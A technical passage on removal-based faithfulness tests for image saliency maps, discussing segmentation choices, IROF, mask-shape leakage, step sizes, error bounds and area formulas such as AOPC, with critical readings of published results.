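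D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the picture and m is the compactness. With a high m, position dominates and the segments are nearly square. With a low m, they follow colour borders into irregular shapes. Each centre only competes for pixels in a window of 2S by 2S, so no segment can grow much larger than that.

Compact watershed treats the image as a landscape in which edges are ridges. Water rises from a set of starting points, and each basin becomes a segment. The number of starting points determines the number of segments, and a compactness setting keeps the basins regular in shape.

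Felzenszwalb's method links neighbouring pixels and weights each link by how much the two pixels differ. It merges groups of pixels when the difference between the groups is small compared with the differences inside them. A scale setting makes the segments larger or smaller overall, but their number also depends on the picture's contrast, so a clear sky may become one large segment while foliage breaks into dozens.

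Quickshift links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser region, where more pixels have similar colours and positions. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a segment. A longer maximum link distance gives fewer, larger segments, but the tester can't request a particular number of segments.

scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, a page in the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, runs all four on the same photograph.

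| Algorithm | Control over the number | Control over evenness | Requested | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | direct | compactness | 250 | 196 |
| Compact watershed | direct | compactness | 250 | 256 |
| Felzenszwalb | indirect, through the scale | none | – | 194 |
| Quickshift | indirect, through the maximum distance | indirect | – | 695 |

Even SLIC missed the requested number of segments by a fifth. *Superpixels* (2016) evaluated many superpixel algorithms and found that poor results were associated with large variation in the number of segments generated. In a removal test, this variation means that the average may combine a 60-step curve from one image with a 600-step curve from another.

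Segment Anything is a neural network that outlines objects. To divide a whole picture, a program prompts it with a grid of points and collects the outlines it returns. *DSEG-LIME* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) used 32 points per side. The outlines overlap (a person and the person's shirt, for example), leave gaps and vary greatly in size. A removal test needs every pixel to belong to exactly one segment, so *DSEG-LIME* dropped outlines smaller than 500 pixels, arranged the rest in a tree with parts placed under the wholes they belong to, kept the top level, and assigned each leftover region to the nearest segment. This left an average of about 16 segments per picture. The density of the grid affects the number of segments, but the tester cannot set that number or make the segments similar in size.

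### IROF, a removal test with segments

The best-known segment-based test is IROF, short for "iterative removal of features". Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, designed it to avoid the redundancy between neighbouring pixels. It has five steps:

1. Divide each image into segments. Rieger and Hansen used SLIC with 300 segments.
2. Average the saliency map's scores within each segment and sort the segments from high to low.
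3. Replace the segments one after another with the mean colour of the dataset.
4. After each replacement, run the network and divide its score for the class by its score for the intact image, so that every curve starts at 1.
5. Take the area over the curve and average it over all images. A larger area is better.

For N images, the score of an attribution method is

IROF = (1/N) · Σₙ AOC( F(xₙ with the top l segments replaced) / F(xₙ) ), for l = 0, 1, …, L,

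where F is the network's score for the class, L is the number of segments and AOC is the area over the curve. In the example with the four strips of the cow photograph, the scores 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 become 1, 0.56, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. The area under this curve is 0.35, so the IROF score is 0.65.

Rieger and Hansen compared IROF with older tests by measuring how clearly each test separates a real saliency map from a random choice. On 40 images, they replaced the 10% of segments that a Saliency map ranked highest, replaced randomly chosen segments for comparison, and ran a paired t-test on the results, where a smaller p-value means a clearer separation. They did the same with square regions, following Samek and colleagues, and with an equivalent number of single pixels.

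| Unit | Replacement | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | mean colour | 5.44 | 0.0000036 |
| Squares | unclear | 2.77 | 0.0087 |
| Pixels | mean colour | 2.10 | 0.043 |
| Pixels | black | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| Segments | black | 1.58 | 0.12 |

Rieger and Hansen captioned their table "All p-values <0.05", but both values for black filler are above 0.05. With black filler, segments were also slightly worse than pixels at separating the map from random choice, so the advantage of segments on these images depended on filling with the mean colour. The comparison with squares is hard to interpret because Rieger and Hansen describe the filler inconsistently. They first say the squares were filled with the mean colour, then list the mean colour as an advantage over the uniform noise of the older test. The squares may have done worse because of their shape or their filler.

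Results for Grad-CAM on ResNet101 favour segments more clearly. Segments had a t-value of 7.81 with the mean colour and 4.73 with black, against 3.32 for squares and 3.26 for pixels with the mean colour. For black pixels, t was −1.75 (p = 0.089), so blackening random pixels seems to have done more damage than blackening the top pixels of the Grad-CAM map, as in Wang and Wang's experiment. Randomly chosen segments leave solid holes instead of scattered ones, so the comparison is fairer. The corresponding tables for SmoothGrad and Saliency contain identical numbers, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

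Gevaert and colleagues provide independent support. They modified a correlation test like that of Schulz and colleagues to hide random sets of segments instead of pixels, and this raised its signal-to-noise ratio on high-dimensional images.

However, a test may separate a map from random choice without measuring faithfulness. Rieger and Hansen included the Sobel filter as a control, which marks edges in the picture and does not use the network. On ResNet50, its IROF score was 75.6%, much closer to the best method, Grad-CAM (78.5%), than to random removal (65.5%), and just below Saliency and integrated gradients (76.2% each). On a network that classifies skin diseases, it scored 30.3%, higher than both Saliency (25.7%) and integrated gradients (29.2%). Segments with strong edges probably often belong to the main object, so an edge map can pick out important segments without any information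 about the model. A comparison with random order alone would not have shown this. The t-tests also covered only the removal of the top 10% of segments, while the IROF score uses the whole curve.

Rieger and Hansen chose 300 segments ad hoc. They chose SLIC because it was available and fast. Preliminary runs with Quickshift gave similar results, so they hypothesized that IROF is not sensitive to the segmentation algorithm, but added that confirming this would take a more thorough study with more algorithms.

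Later software treats these choices differently. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating saliency maps, uses SLIC by default and offers Felzenszwalb's method as the alternative. Its documentation lists no setting for the number of segments. Another toolkit, attribench, also uses SLIC. Gevaert and colleagues used about 100 SLIC segments, a third of the original number. If the hypothesis is wrong, IROF scores from different software may not be comparable.

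### Segments of unequal size

One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that some algorithms produce segments of very different sizes. The tester then has to decide whether to rank segments by their mean or total score, and whether the horizontal axis counts segments or pixels. Neither decision matters when all segments are the same size.

Suppose a picture of a cow has four segments, and the largest covers 40% of the image. The model adds up the segments' contributions, which total 10. The saliency map is perfect because it spreads each segment's true contribution evenly over that segment's pixels.

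| | Body | Head | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Total contribution | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution per 1% of the picture | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Ranking by total score removes the body first, then the head, the grass and the sky, and the model's output falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. Ranking by mean score removes the head before the body, and the output falls from 10 to 7, 3, 1 and 0. Dividing the outputs by 10 and joining the points with straight lines gives the following areas under the two curves, where lower is better.

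| | Axis counts segments | Axis counts pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by total score | 0.375 | 0.428 |
| Ranked by mean score | 0.400 | 0.348 |

The same perfect map gets four different results, and which ranking is better depends on the axis. When every segment takes up the same width on the axis, the curve falls fastest if the segment with the largest total contribution is removed first. When a segment's width is proportional to its size, removing the body takes up 40% of the axis, so the curve falls faster if the small, dense head is removed first. This holds for any additive model.

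IROF ranks segments by their mean score but measures the x-axis in segments removed. In this example, the perfect map gets an IROF score of 1 − 0.400 = 0.600. A faulty map that scores the body's pixels above the head's would get a higher score, 0.625, because IROF would remove the body first. Ranking segments by total score, or measuring the axis in pixels, would remove the contradiction.

When the scores are noisy, a mean over 50 pixels fluctuates more than a mean over 5,000, so ranking segments by their mean score tends to push small ones to the top and bottom. Ranking by total score favours large segments, because many small positive scores can add up to more than a few high ones. Large segments also make the curve coarser. If the first segment removed covers 40% of the picture, there is no measurement between 0% and 40% removed.

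With 300 SLIC segments of about 13 by 13 pixels, these effects should be small. They can be large with Felzenszwalb's method or Segment Anything, where a single segment may cover the whole sky. Switching from SLIC to Felzenszwalb's method in Quantus can therefore increase these effects as well as move the segment borders.

### Outlines that reveal the object

Segments follow the borders of objects, so removing one can leave a hole with a recognizable shape. If a tester replaces every segment of a cow with grey, the animal's texture and colour disappear but its silhouette remains against the meadow, and a classifier may still recognize the shape.

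Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem for pixel removal in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right side of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing it leaves a hole on the same side. Anyone can then tell the answer from the position of the hole, even though the object is gone.

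They describe the effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the picture after removal and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the total information that the altered picture gives about the class. I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the hole, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add if the altered picture were already known. If the filler is a fixed colour, the mask is easy to recover from the altered picture, so this last term is close to zero and the left side includes nearly all the information from the hole's shape.

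To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The masks came from variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

This result applies most directly to tests that retrain the model on altered pictures, because the new model can learn to classify pictures from the holes. An ordinary deletion test keeps the original model, which has had no such training. The 80% therefore shows how much information the holes contain, but an ordinary classifier may use much less of it.

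To hide the removed regions, Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. When missing pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the MoRF and LeRF rankings of eight attribution methods had almost no correlation (0.01 without retraining, −0.01 with it). With the weighted average, the correlations rose to 0.58 and 0.61. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the disagreement. But their method also makes the images look more natural, which could improve agreement even if leakage played no role.

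In a segment-based test, leakage should be strongest when the segments follow whole objects, because removing a few of them is then enough to trace an object's outline. In the MoRF order, this outline keeps the model's score high after the object is gone, which makes a good map look worse. In the LeRF order, filling in the background traces the same outline, and the higher score makes the map look better.

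### How much the shape of segments matters

Blücher and colleagues compared four kinds of segments: squares, SLIC segments with the default compactness, SLIC segments with a tenth of that compactness, and Segment Anything segments. To keep the number of segments from affecting the result, they selected images with about 75 segments each. They compared the reliability scores, which are the areas under the random-removal curves.

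Segments from Segment Anything scored higher than the other shapes with all three simple replacements, meaning that the model recognized more of the altered pictures. Blücher and colleagues connect this with the leakage that Rong and colleagues had described. This is evidence that outlines also help an ordinary classifier that has not been retrained. Some of the higher score may come from the shapes of the holes, so it is not necessarily an advantage.

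The two inpainting methods scored lower as the segments became more irregular. A hole with the exact outline of a cow's head is harder to fill plausibly than a square one. The choice of replacement mattered least with Segment Anything, because its segments raised the low scores of the simple fillers and lowered the high scores of the inpainting methods.

Blücher and colleagues found that segment shape had the smallest effect of the choices they studied. They therefore conclude that a compute-heavy model such as Segment Anything is generally not worth using, and that combining it with diffusion inpainting can even do harm.

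This only partly supports Rieger and Hansen's hypothesis. Blücher and colleagues measured how segment shape affects random-removal curves, which don't use saliency maps. A change of shape could favour one attribution method over another even if it left the average curve almost unchanged. Their ranking experiment with 40 settings varied the replacement, the model and the number of segments, but not the shape, so it can't show whether shape affects the ranking.

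The same experiment suggests that the number of segments deserves more attention than the algorithm. Of the settings varied, the number of segments was most closely tied to how far a ranking departed from the most common one. Its correlations were 0.57 for MoRF and 0.53 for LeRF, compared with 0.57 and 0.41 for the replacement. Rieger and Hansen's ad hoc choice of 300 segments may therefore affect an IROF ranking more than their choice of SLIC.

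### Evidence from segments that produce saliency maps

Most studies that compare segmentation algorithms look at how saliency maps are made. They often find large differences between algorithms, but these don't necessarily carry over to faithfulness tests. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so a segment that is half cow and half sky makes the map wrong in one half. In a removal test, the same segment makes the test coarser for every map being compared.

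Schallner and colleagues ran LIME on a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 correctly detected infections, they measured how much LIME's top segment overlapped an area that people had marked as relevant, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Segmentation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
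| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 |

Schallner and colleagues tuned each algorithm to maximize this overlap, and also scored Quickshift with its default settings. Tuning raised Quickshift's score by 0.37, while the tuned algorithms differ by at most 0.12, so the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The same should hold for faithfulness tests, since the settings determine the size and number of the segments. The scores themselves don't carry over, because they measure agreement with human markings and because the segments that fit a round parasite best may not suit other pictures.

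*AttributionLab* (2023) tested LIME's faithfulness in controlled environments, at two values of a test parameter γ. LIME failed at γ = 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's method and at γ = 0.6 with Quickshift, but passed both times with Segment Anything. Segments that follow objects therefore seem to help LIME, but they may not match what a classifier uses. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) gives an example with a photograph that includes a person and classifiers trained on a dataset with no class for humans. Segments derived from the classifiers' internal activations did not separate the person from the surroundings. An algorithm that uses only colours or object outlines cannot detect that a classifier treats the person as background.

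Knab and colleagues tested LIME with each of five segmentation algorithms on 50 images, using settings that gave similar numbers of segments. With SLIME, a more stable variant of LIME, hiding the top segments changed the model's prediction for 33 images when the segments came from Segment Anything, and for 17 to 22 images with the other algorithms. The differences were much smaller when they kept only the top segments. The prediction then stayed the same for 38 images with Segment Anything, 38 with Felzenszwalb's method and 32 to 36 with the rest.

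They also removed segments one at a time until the predicted class changed, and measured the area under the curve. Segment Anything had the smallest area with SLIME (0.38, against 0.70 for SLIC), but with standard LIME its area was 1.25, against 0.68 for SLIC. Since a probability can't exceed 1, an area above 1 is only possible if the axis counts removed segments rather than the share of the picture removed. They also tested each version of LIME on its own segments, so changing the segmentation algorithm changed both the map and the test. Segment Anything's smaller area with SLIME could therefore come from better scores or from removing larger pieces of the object at each step.

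*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) avoided this problem by testing all maps in the same way. Pihlgren and Främling computed maps with a 7 by 7 grid or with SLIC started from 49 centres, then removed pixels in ten equal steps and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They used 1,000 images, three convolutional networks and several formulas for turning the model's outputs into scores. The table gives averages, as percentages, over many combinations of the other settings. PDA uses the average drop in output when a segment is hidden, RISE uses the average output when it is visible, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

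| Formula | Grid, one score per segment | SLIC, one score per segment | Grid, smoothed pixel scores | SLIC, smoothed pixel scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points for maps with one score per segment, while the best and worst formulas differed by only about one point. SHAP also moved from last place to second, although the differences are small. A paper that compares LIME on Quickshift segments with RISE on a grid may therefore mostly be comparing segmentations. Smoothing the scores across segment borders also helped, but part of that gain may come from the order in which the test removes pixels. That order is arbitrary within a segment when all its pixels have the same score, but smoothing makes the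 test remove the centre of a segment before its edges.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing Rieger and Hansen's hypothesis in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024). They average the gradients within each superpixel, mainly to make maps from separately trained networks more alike. They report that the choice of superpixel algorithm had minimal effect, but base this on a visual comparison of simple gradient maps. They recommend 1,000 to 2,000 groups per image as a compromise between stability and faithfulness. A faithfulness test doesn't need maps from different networks to agree, so this range is no guide to the number of segments for IROF.

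Gong and colleagues' deletion results are more informative for testers, because averaging a map over segments has nearly the same effect as switching the test's unit from pixels to segments. If every pixel in a segment has the same score, a pixel deletion test removes the whole segment before it moves on to the next one. The following results are for 200 ImageNet images, with the same number of superpixels, squares and random groups. The values are areas under the deletion curve in percent, and lower is better.

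| Method | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 14.9 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 25.1 |

SmoothGrad is best with superpixels, 2.3 points ahead of integrated gradients. With squares, integrated gradients is best and SmoothGrad comes third, 2.4 points behind. The shape of the units can therefore change which method ranks first, even though it had the smallest effect on Blücher and colleagues' random-removal curves. For these two methods, the match with a segment-based test is only approximate, because both combine gradients from several altered copies of the picture, and Gong and colleagues may have redrawn the superpixels for each copy. Superpixels and squares also differ more than the outputs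 of SLIC and Quickshift do, so Rieger and Hansen's hypothesis may still hold for two algorithms that produce segments of similar number and size, but nobody in these studies ranked the same pixel-level maps with both algorithms.

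## Setting the step size, the stopping point and the area formula

After choosing the units and sorting them by saliency score, a tester still has to decide how often to run the model, when to stop, and how to turn the model's recorded scores into one number. These choices don't change the saliency map or the order of removal, but they can change which of two maps gets the better result.

### What small steps cost

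Running the model after each pixel is changed in a 224 by 224 picture takes 50,176 runs for one curve. Changing 224 pixels at a time takes 224 runs, and changing 10% of the pixels at a time takes 10. Comparing ten attribution methods on 1,000 pictures requires 10,000 curves, or about 502 million runs with single-pixel steps, 2.24 million with 224-pixel steps, and 100,000 with 10% steps.

Each additional replacement requires the same number of runs again. Schinagl and colleagues tested on 50,000 pictures with three replacements, so computing the deletion score of one method with single-pixel steps would have taken 7.5 billion runs.

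Samek and colleagues report that two configurations of their test, with 5,040 pictures each, took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. They removed 100 of the roughly 637 regions in each picture. Removing all of them at the same speed would have taken more than nine days.

Later papers chose very different compromises. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, remove 224 pixels per step, and Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, remove 1%. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* uses steps of 10% and *Soft Local Completeness* uses steps of 5%. Both include a test that gradually blacks out the picture and excludes the two ends of the curve from the area calculation. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, also remove 5% at a time but stop at 45%.

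| | Step | Part of the curve used | Altered pictures per curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | one 9 × 9 region (0.157%) | first 15.7% | 100 |
| Englebert and colleagues | 224 pixels (0.45%) | all | 224 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 1% | all | 100 |
| *Soft Local Completeness* | 5% | 5% to 95% | 19 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 5% | up to 45% | 9 |
| *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* | 10% | 10% to 90% | 9 |

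### How large steps can reverse a comparison

Suppose two saliency maps for the same picture give these deletion curves:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Map B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas below them. Each step is 0.25 wide, and the first and last scores count half. Map A's area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.425, and map B's is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.35. Map B does better because a smaller area is better.

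If the tester runs the model only at 0%, 50% and 100%, map A's area is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.35, and map B's is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.40. Map A does better, although neither curve has changed.

The reversal happens because the larger steps skip the measurement at 25%. A straight line from map A's starting score to its score at 50% gives 0.6 at 25%, but the real score there is 0.9. For map B, the line gives 0.65, but the real score is 0.5. The larger steps therefore make map A look better than it is and map B look worse.

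Larger steps can reverse the order of two maps only if their curves cross. If one curve is never above the other, it won't be above it at any measured point either. Plotting the curves is therefore a useful check, although the plot won't show a crossing that falls between two measurements.

Such a crossing is easy to miss with steps of 10%, because much of a deletion curve's fall can happen before the first measurement. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) cites an example from the RISE paper in which removing about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the predicted class.

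### How large the error can be

The error has an upper limit that depends only on the number of steps and how much the curve moves up and down. Suppose the tester uses K equal steps, each 1/K wide. Over one step, the measured score goes from a to b, and the curve's total movement, counting both rises and falls, is v.

At any point inside the step, the curve has some score y. It has to move from a to y and then from y to b, so |y − a| + |y − b| is at most v. It follows that y is at most v/2 away from the midpoint (a + b)/2. The trapezoid has exactly this midpoint as its average height, so its area is wrong by at most v/2 times the width, or v/(2K). Adding up all the steps gives

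error ≤ V / (2K),

where V is the total movement of the whole curve, which mathematicians call its total variation. If the curve never rises, V is just the starting score minus the final score. With 10 steps and a curve that falls from 1 to 0, the error can be up to 0.05.

Two curves come close to this limit. In one, the score drops to 0 as soon as the first pixels are missing, so the true area is almost 0. In the other, the score stays at 1 until just before the 10% mark and then drops to 0, so the true area is almost 0.10. A test with 10 steps records the same scores for both curves and gives each an area of 0.05. The measured gap between two maps can therefore be wrong by twice the limit for one curve.

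| Step | Runs | Largest error in one area | Largest error in the gap between two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 224 pixels | 224 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 |

These figures apply when both curves fall from 1 to 0 without rising. A dip of 0.2 followed by a recovery adds 0.4 to V. Hama and colleagues note that curves can be much less regular for regression models, which predict a quantity such as a house price instead of a class.

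A smooth curve has a much smaller error. For example, if the score is e^(−10t) when a share t of the picture is missing, the true area is 0.100 and 10 steps give 0.108. For the slower curve e^(−5t), the true area is 0.199 and 10 steps give 0.203. Both results are too high because the straight lines between points run above a curve of this shape. The error is larger for the steeper curve, which belongs to the better map, so large steps understate that map's lead.

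The error grows when testers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, as Englebert and colleagues and *Soft Local Completeness* do. An insertion curve that rises quickly and then flattens bends the opposite way from the deletion curve, so the insertion area is too low while the deletion area is too high. The difference is therefore too low by the sum of the two errors.

Testing more images doesn't remove this kind of error. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, records the model's confidence in steps of 5% and reports 95% confidence intervals based on the areas for individual images. These intervals reflect how much the areas vary between images. If every curve had the shape e^(−10t), steps of 5% would make every area, and therefore the average over any number of images, too high by 0.002.

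### Better ways to spend the same number of runs

For a curve that falls early, narrow steps at the start and wider steps later are more efficient than equal steps. The error in each step is at most half its width times the curve's movement within it, so narrow steps help most where the curve is steep. Suppose a curve falls from 1 to 0.2 over the first 10% of the picture and from 0.2 to 0 over the rest. With 20 equal steps, the total error is at most 0.025. With ten steps of 1% followed by ten steps of 9%, it is at most 0.013. The tester then has to weight each step by its width, because a simple average of the scores would give the first 10% of the picture half the total weight.

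Another option is to measure at random points. Møller and colleagues prove that with n random points on a curve with d units, the probability of an error larger than t is at most

2 · exp( −2nt² / ((1 − (n − 1)/d)(b − a)) ),

where a and b are the lowest and highest values on the curve. For a picture with 50,176 pixels and a curve that ranges from 0 to 1, a tester needs about 730 random points to be 95% sure of an error below 0.05. Ten equal steps guarantee the same accuracy if the curve never rises. The advantage of random points is that the formula holds for a curve of any shape. Because their errors average out, they also suit Møller and colleagues' purpose, which is to train a network on a rough estimate of the area that changes at every training step.

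Schinagl and colleagues also estimate the area during training, using equal steps. They trained versions of their network with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps and found that its maps improved up to 16 steps and hardly at all after that, so they conclude that 16 steps approximate the curve densely enough. This is good evidence for training, where errors can cancel out over many pictures, but it doesn't show that 16 steps are enough to compare two finished maps, because the error in one area can still be as large as 0.03.

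### What this means for published gaps

Many published differences between methods are about as large as the possible error, or smaller. Englebert and colleagues report deletion areas on ResNet50 of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.29 for three versions of their method, 0.29 for Zoom-CAM, 0.30 for Layer-CAM and 0.31 for Grad-CAM. Rounding to two decimals can change the gap between two of these areas by up to 0.01, while the step size, with 224 steps, can change it by at most 0.0045.

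Cooper and colleagues used 100 steps, which allows an error of up to 0.01 in the difference between two methods' scores. On the COCO image collection, their method had an insertion area of 0.68, against 0.67 for Grad-CAM. That difference is no larger than the possible error, even before rounding. On a second collection, VOC07, both methods scored 0.67. These results therefore only weakly support the claim that their method "outperforms" all the others on insertion, at least for Grad-CAM.

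The gaps in Schinagl and colleagues' results are smaller still. For ViT-B/16, the deletion areas of their method and TIS differed by 0.0039, and guaranteeing their order takes more than 250 equal steps. LeGrad and Transition Attention, two other methods in the comparison, differed by only 0.0012, which would take more than 800 steps. If a tester had measured the same areas with steps of 10%, they could have used the limit to confirm only that Grad-CAM, at 0.2858, was worse than the others.

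A gap below the limit may still be real, because the limit covers the worst case and similar curves have similar errors that mostly cancel out. But with 10 or 20 steps, the numbers alone can't establish a lead of 0.01. The tester would have to repeat at least part of the test with smaller steps.

### Stopping before the picture is empty

Samek and colleagues stop after 15.7% of the picture because they are mainly interested in the most relevant regions, not in the order of the irrelevant ones. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test. As more pixels are removed, the picture looks less like the data the model normally handles, so the model's output becomes less representative. Nielsen and colleagues stop at 45% because they expect the most meaningful changes at the beginning.

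A deletion test that stops after removing 15% of the pixels checks only the top of the ranking, since the order of the remaining 85% has no effect on the score. In a complete run, that order does affect the score, but often only slightly. Gevaert and colleagues remove every segment in their version of IROF and still class it as a test of the top of the ranking. Once the important segments are gone, the model's output is low and removing the others changes it little.

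Early stopping is less useful when the test removes the least relevant units first. The first 15% is then mostly background, so the model's score may hardly change, and good maps are hard to distinguish from mediocre ones.

Stopping an insertion test early keeps the most heavily damaged pictures and leaves out the nearly intact ones. Nielsen and colleagues restore at most 45% of the pixels in their insertion test, so every picture they use is at least 55% filler. Stopping early is therefore not a suitable way to avoid unnatural pictures in insertion tests.

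Leaving out both ends of the curve can also reduce the weight of the first remaining score. If the area runs from 10% to 90% and the tester uses the trapezoid rule, the score at 10% counts only half as much as the score at 20% because it is the first point. In a deletion test, the scores of good and bad maps often differ most at 10%.

Hama and colleagues prefer to replace every feature before stopping. All removal orders then share a starting score and a final score, so the maps' scores can differ only in between. If the tester stops early, the final score depends on the map, which affects some area formulas more than others.

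### AOPC and the number of steps

Samek and colleagues define the AOPC, their average drop from the starting score, as

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩, for k = 0, 1, …, L.

Here L is the number of removal steps, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k steps, f is the model's score, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures. A larger AOPC is better. The term for k = 0 is always zero, because nothing has been removed yet.

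The AOPC depends on L, the number of regions perturbed, even if the map and the curve stay the same. In the setup of Samek and colleagues, suppose the score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over all 637 regions. The AOPC is then 0.08 if L is 100 and 0.50 if L is 637.

The ranking of two maps can also depend on L. In the following example, map C causes a steep drop that soon levels off, while map D causes a slower but longer decline.

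| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with map C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Score with map D | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AOPC of map C up to this point | – | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.413 | 0.530 |
| AOPC of map D up to this point | – | 0.150 | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

Map C is better if the tester stops after one step, but map D is better at every later stopping point. Both results are correct, because map C identifies the most important quarter of the picture more accurately, while map D is better at ranking all parts of the picture.

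Samek and colleagues plot the AOPC against L, relative to a random order, instead of picking a single stopping point. On MIT Places, one of their three photograph collections, the plot shows that maps built from partial derivatives clearly beat random order "at least initially", a qualification that a single value at the end of the curve would not have shown.

The AOPC also depends on the step size, because the zero term is part of the average. If the score drops from 1 to 0 at the first step and stays there, the AOPC is 10/11 (0.91) with 10 steps and 100/101 (0.99) with 100 steps. Two papers that remove the same share of the picture in steps of different sizes can therefore report different values for equally good maps.

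### Sums, means and trapezoids

The simplest formula adds all the recorded scores. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of scores and therefore the sum. For a curve that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the sum is 5.5 with 10 steps, 10.5 with 20 steps and 50.5 with 100 steps. Sums from tests with different step sizes are therefore not comparable.

For convenience, Hama and colleagues compute the area as a plain sum in their proofs, with a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to the number of features, n. They note that Petsiuk and colleagues' axis runs from 0 to 1, so that the area relates to a proportion of the pixels. A plain sum over 38 features of a house isn't comparable with one over 12, and dividing each sum by its n corrects for this.

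Dividing by the number of scores removes most of the dependence on step size, but the exact formula still affects the result. Møller and colleagues, Gevaert and colleagues, and Schinagl and colleagues all define the area as the mean of the scores from the first removal onward. The AOPC also includes the starting score. The next table applies three formulas to the curve e^(−10t), whose true area is 0.100.

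| Formula | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean without the starting score | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.095 |
| Trapezoid rule | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Mean with the starting score | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.104 |

With 10 steps, the same 11 scores give an area of 0.058, 0.108 or 0.144, depending on the formula. These differences are larger than most published gaps between methods. A paper that copies a competitor's result from an earlier paper, instead of repeating the test, may therefore be comparing areas computed with different formulas.

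Within one test, the trapezoid area and the plain sum always rank maps the same way if the tester removes everything in equal steps. Hama and colleagues show that, on their axis, the trapezoid area equals the plain sum minus the average of the first and last scores, and those two scores are the same for every order of removal.

That no longer holds if the tester stops early. In the example with maps C and D, stopping at 50% gives an AOPC of 0.350 for map C and 0.367 for map D, so map D is better by AOPC. The trapezoid areas up to the same point are 0.306 for map C and 0.325 for map D. A lower area is better, so map C is better by the trapezoid rule. The two formulas disagree because the last score counts fully in the AOPC and only half in the trapezoid rule. With 100 steps, one score has much less influence, so such disagreements should be rarer.

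### Adjusting for the starting and final scores

For a photograph of an albatross, Hama and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.27. They say this can be interpreted as the classifier no longer recognizing the bird at all once about 27% of the pixels are removed. That interpretation fits a score that stays near 1 and then drops sharply. But a score that starts at 0.54 and falls in a straight line to 0 gives the same area. Dividing every score by the starting score distinguishes the two cases, because the first area stays at about 0.27 and the second rises to 0.50.

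For a single picture, this division doesn't change the order of the maps, since they all have the same starting score. It can change the order when the tester averages over several pictures, as Rieger and Hansen do in IROF. Suppose the model starts at 0.9 on one picture and at 0.2 on another:

| | Area, picture 1 | Area, picture 2 | Average area | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map E | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.417 |
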